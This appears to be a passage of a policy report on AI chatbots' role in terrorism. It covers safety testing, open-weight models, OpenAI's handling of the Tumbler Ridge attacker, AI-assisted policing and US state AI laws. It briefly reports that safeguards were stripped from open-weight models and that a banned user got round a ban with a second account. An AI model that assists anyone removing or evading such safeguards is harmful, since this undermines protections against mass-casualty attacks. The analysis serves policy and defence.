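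Another problem with refusal rates is that they count a question about knives and a question about mass killing equally. A model that refuses 95 per cent of requests but fully explains one very dangerous weapon could be worse than a model that answers half of all questions about knives.

In a larger test in October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism gave more weight to severity. It rated more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model could fail by scoring below 90 out of 100 or by giving a single "complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject". Under the second rule, a model that fully answered one in a hundred such questions would fail a 100-question test 63 per cent of the time, and one that answered one in a thousand would fail about 10 per cent of the time. This strictness makes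 sense if one answer could help to kill thousands of people, but it means that the models that failed could range from those that nearly always refuse to those that hardly ever do.

### How access spreads

The most capable models usually appear first on their developers' own servers, where the company can refuse requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. Months later another developer releases an open-weight model of similar ability, and anyone who runs it privately escapes those controls.

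Byman and Subrahmanian think that the newest models on public sharing sites are probably not far behind those of the large AI companies. They don't say how long the gap is, and it could differ between help with physical attacks and general ability.

Anyone can alter an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the altered copies once they are in circulation. When Tech Against Terrorism tested two models altered this way, they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of its requests. Without such changes, open-weight models are not always easier to misuse than closed ones, as the organisation found that the safest and least safe models did not divide neatly into the two groups.

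There are also many models to watch. Byman and Subrahmanian report that on 26 May 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 models that generate text. Many are small or are variations on the same few originals, so an attacker has far fewer distinct, capable models to choose from. The best open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer, so most people who want their full ability have to rent access from a hosting company. Hosting companies could monitor their customers much as OpenAI does, so Fishman wants them to build teams to do it.

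Safeguards on a closed model therefore delay access to its abilities more than they prevent it. How much the delay is worth depends on how long defenders need:

Months without the defence = months needed to prepare it − months until an open-weight model catches up

Suppose a defence takes a year to prepare and work begins when the closed model comes out. A three-month gap leaves nine months without the defence, and a seven-month gap leaves five.

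Even three months would be enough to test what a new model can do, warn suppliers and the police about particular dangers, and update the software that flags suspicious orders. Hosting sites can decide how to treat altered copies before any appear. Tech Against Terrorism wants controls on how sites distribute open-weight models and how developers evaluate them, but it doesn't call for a ban. It also asks governments to track the spread of copies without safeguards.

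Larger efforts take too long. The results of the Boston laboratory trial came out about half a year after it ended. The government's chatbot test took about seven months from the spring to publication, so if open-weight models trail the tested ones by less than that, they had caught up before the public read about the test. New York's legislature passed its law on advanced AI in June 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027.

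Defenders can gain time by starting work before a model is released. Western governments already press developers to submit their most advanced models for security review, but Tech Against Terrorism says these reviews focus on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and treat terrorism as secondary.

Attackers are also slow to adopt new tools. Most of the known cases involve ordinary commercial chatbots, although capable open-weight models were available for much of that time. People who use private models leave fewer traces, so the known cases exaggerate the pattern. But convenience probably matters to attackers as it does to everyone else, and a safeguard on a popular chatbot can still stop someone who never looks for an alternative.

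### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

A company that runs its own model can look for dangerous users as well as dangerous requests. The shooting at Tumbler Ridge shows how hard it is to decide what to do after finding a dangerous user.

OpenAI staff had flagged the future attacker for using ChatGPT in ways linked to potential violence, according to the CCDH summary in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*. The company banned her but didn't tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", in the words of Ann O'Leary, its vice president for global policy. Security Management reports that the attacker got round the ban by opening a second account and kept talking to the chatbot before the attack.

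The family of a badly wounded child is suing OpenAI, alleging that it had "specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning" and did nothing about it. OpenAI's description and the family's could both be accurate, because a person can seriously plan an attack long before it is imminent. Waiting to act until an attack seems imminent works when someone threatens to shoot people tonight, but it works badly when someone plans over many months, because the clearest signs may come early and the user may later learn to reveal less.

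A ban shows such a user that the company has noticed her, and it may push her towards a new account or another chatbot where nobody knows her history. If the company tells no one else, the people who could visit her home learn nothing. The police already knew a good deal about her, so a report from OpenAI might not have changed the outcome, but it would have given them a recent sign of what she was thinking about.

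After the shooting, OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would get better at detecting people who evade its safeguards and would "prioritize identifying the highest risk offenders". It also said that it had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, and that under the new criteria it would have reported the account it had banned. These are the company's own rules, and it can change them again. Canada's Bill C-34 would add legal duties, but not a duty to report users.

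Looser criteria for reporting users to the police bring in more harmless people. Suppose that under a strict rule a company reports 100 users a year, five of whom are planning attacks, and under a looser rule it reports 2,000, ten of whom are planning attacks. The looser rule finds five more would-be attackers, but it also gives the police the names of 1,895 more people who aren't planning one. Whether that is worth it depends partly on what the police do next, because checking whether someone owns a gun does much less harm than sending armed officers to a teenager's home.

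Keeping banned users out creates a separate privacy problem. To recognise a banned person who returns with a new email address, a company has to store identifying details about the people it bans and compare every new user with them, or ask everyone for proof of identity. Many people want to be anonymous when they ask a chatbot about abuse, illness or sex. If companies shared their lists of banned users, it would be harder for a banned person to switch to another chatbot, but one company's mistake could shut an innocent person out of all their chatbots.

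Monitoring can also reveal organised efforts. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. The company could see this because they used its service, and would not have seen it if they had downloaded an open-weight model instead.

### What defenders gain from AI

Police and intelligence agencies can also use AI. Byman and Subrahmanian expect terrorists and governments to keep adapting to each other, as they did when the British responded to the Provisional IRA's bombs by developing ways to inspect and disarm them remotely.

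Agencies can use AI to look for suspicious purchases, unusual travel and odd financial transactions, and to connect records across separate databases. Software can turn a phone call into text, translate it and give it a threat score, or follow a vehicle in images from drones and satellites. Other programs search social media for posts that glorify attacks or recruit members. Much of this saves labour, as Maven does for an army, so a small team can search material that once needed hundreds of analysts and translators.

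Byman and Subrahmanian warn that such software will also flag innocent people, because terrorism is rare and hard to predict. The number of mistakes depends heavily on whom the police search. Suppose a program correctly flags 90 per cent of people planning attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

| People the program checks | People planning attacks | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
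|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million members of the public | 100 | 90 | About 100,000 |
| 200 people whom relatives or informants reported | 20 | 18 | About 2 |

The same program is nearly useless for finding suspects among the public but very helpful for deciding which reports to follow up first. AI is therefore likely to help the police most when they use it alongside the tips from relatives, informants and the public that already foil many plots. It would do harm if it made people less willing to give tips, for fear that any report would bring an automated investigation of a whole family or community.

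Some of these methods will also work less well if terrorism changes as Byman and Subrahmanian expect. Software that maps a network relies on messages between its members, and a lone attacker who gets advice from a model on his own computer may send none. He still has to get a weapon and travel to a target, so records of purchases and movements may become more useful than intercepted conversations. But those records cover everybody, so using them intrudes on many more people.

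Byman and Subrahmanian suggest that governments misusing AI while claiming to fight terrorism may be one of the greatest long-run dangers. They worry that officials will trust an AI system's score even when the evidence behind it is weak (automation bias). Governments may also accept weaker evidence against foreigners entering the country than against citizens, and could later use surveillance built for finding terrorists to control political opponents. Byman and Subrahmanian want independent experts to audit the companies that sell these systems, and judges and other public bodies to oversee how governments use them.

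Their warning is especially important because the gains go mainly to states, which already have the data and the power to arrest people. A democracy with strong courts might use these tools to stop an attack and then delete the data it doesn't need, but another government could buy the same tools to keep itself in power indefinitely.

In biology, AI could help defenders notice an outbreak sooner or design a vaccine faster. The exercise in which biologists planned how to protect a crop suggests that models can also help people plan a defence outside their own specialty. But defenders face the same practical limits as attackers. Someone still has to manufacture a vaccine, test it and get it to millions of people, and faster design doesn't shorten those steps.

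Unlike any safeguard on a chatbot, checking orders for synthetic DNA works whichever model the customer used, so it would still protect people after an open-weight model caught up with the best closed ones. Nets and other physical barriers against drones have the same advantage.

Byman and Subrahmanian warn against too much confidence in the United Nations conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which bind governments and not lone attackers. They want AI companies to have some obligation to prevent their models from helping to create dangerous agents, and they want an independent body to test whether the protections work. The aim would be to improve the protections, not to punish the companies.

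### Which attacks the laws cover

Two American states have passed laws that require large AI developers to plan for catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 people or $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, including the threshold of more than 50 people.

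The laws' threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured is well within the dangers that Amodei and Bostrom discuss, but most terrorist attacks fall short of it. Clauset and Woodard analysed more than 13,000 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, and only about 100 of them killed more than 50 people. Somewhat more would have passed the threshold because the laws also count serious injuries.

California's definition depends on the kind of harm as well as the number of victims. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder. A chatbot's help with an ordinary bomb meets none of these conditions, however many people the bomb kills.

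| Attack, if a chatbot had helped to plan it | More than 50 killed or seriously injured? | A kind of harm on California's list? |
|---|---|---|
| A shooting like the one at Tumbler Ridge | No | No |
| A truck bomb like the one in Oklahoma City | Yes | No |
| A nerve-agent attack like the one in Tokyo | Probably | Yes, if the help was at expert level |
| An engineered pandemic | Yes | Yes, if the help was at expert level |

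Conventional attacks therefore fall outside the law mainly because of the weapons used. Lowering the threshold from 50 victims to ten would bring more small chemical attacks under the law, but no additional shootings or ordinary bombings. Both bombing plans in the government's test would still fall outside it.

California's law also excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This follows the idea of uplift, since a company shouldn't be held responsible for repeating what is already published. But how the exclusion applies is open to dispute when a model adds no new facts and assembles a plan in hours. The law also excludes the lawful activities of the federal government, so it does little to regulate the military systems that have contributed to far more deaths than chatbots have.

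One good reason for a narrow definition is that a broader one could lead companies to refuse the many people who have lawful reasons to ask about guns and explosives. Another is that widening the list of harms would not cover the modest open-weight models that Fishman thinks are good enough for many terrorists, because the laws apply only to models that took an enormous amount of computing to train.

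The US House of Representatives has looked at terrorism more broadly but proposed a much weaker remedy. In November 2025 it passed a bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorist organisations use generative AI, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026). In March 2026 August Pfluger, the bill's sponsor, also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for a wider review of how violent extremists use new technology. Yearly assessments could cover ordinary bombings and shootings, but they would place no duty on AI companies. They could also miss much of the change, because an ability limited to closed models at one assessment might be available in free, downloadable models well before the next.

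AI companies can still face lawsuits over smaller attacks. The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims don't need to show that more than 50 people were hurt or that the attacker used an unusual weapon. If they win, AI companies will have a strong financial reason to take smaller attacks seriously, but such a lawsuit can begin only after someone has been harmed.
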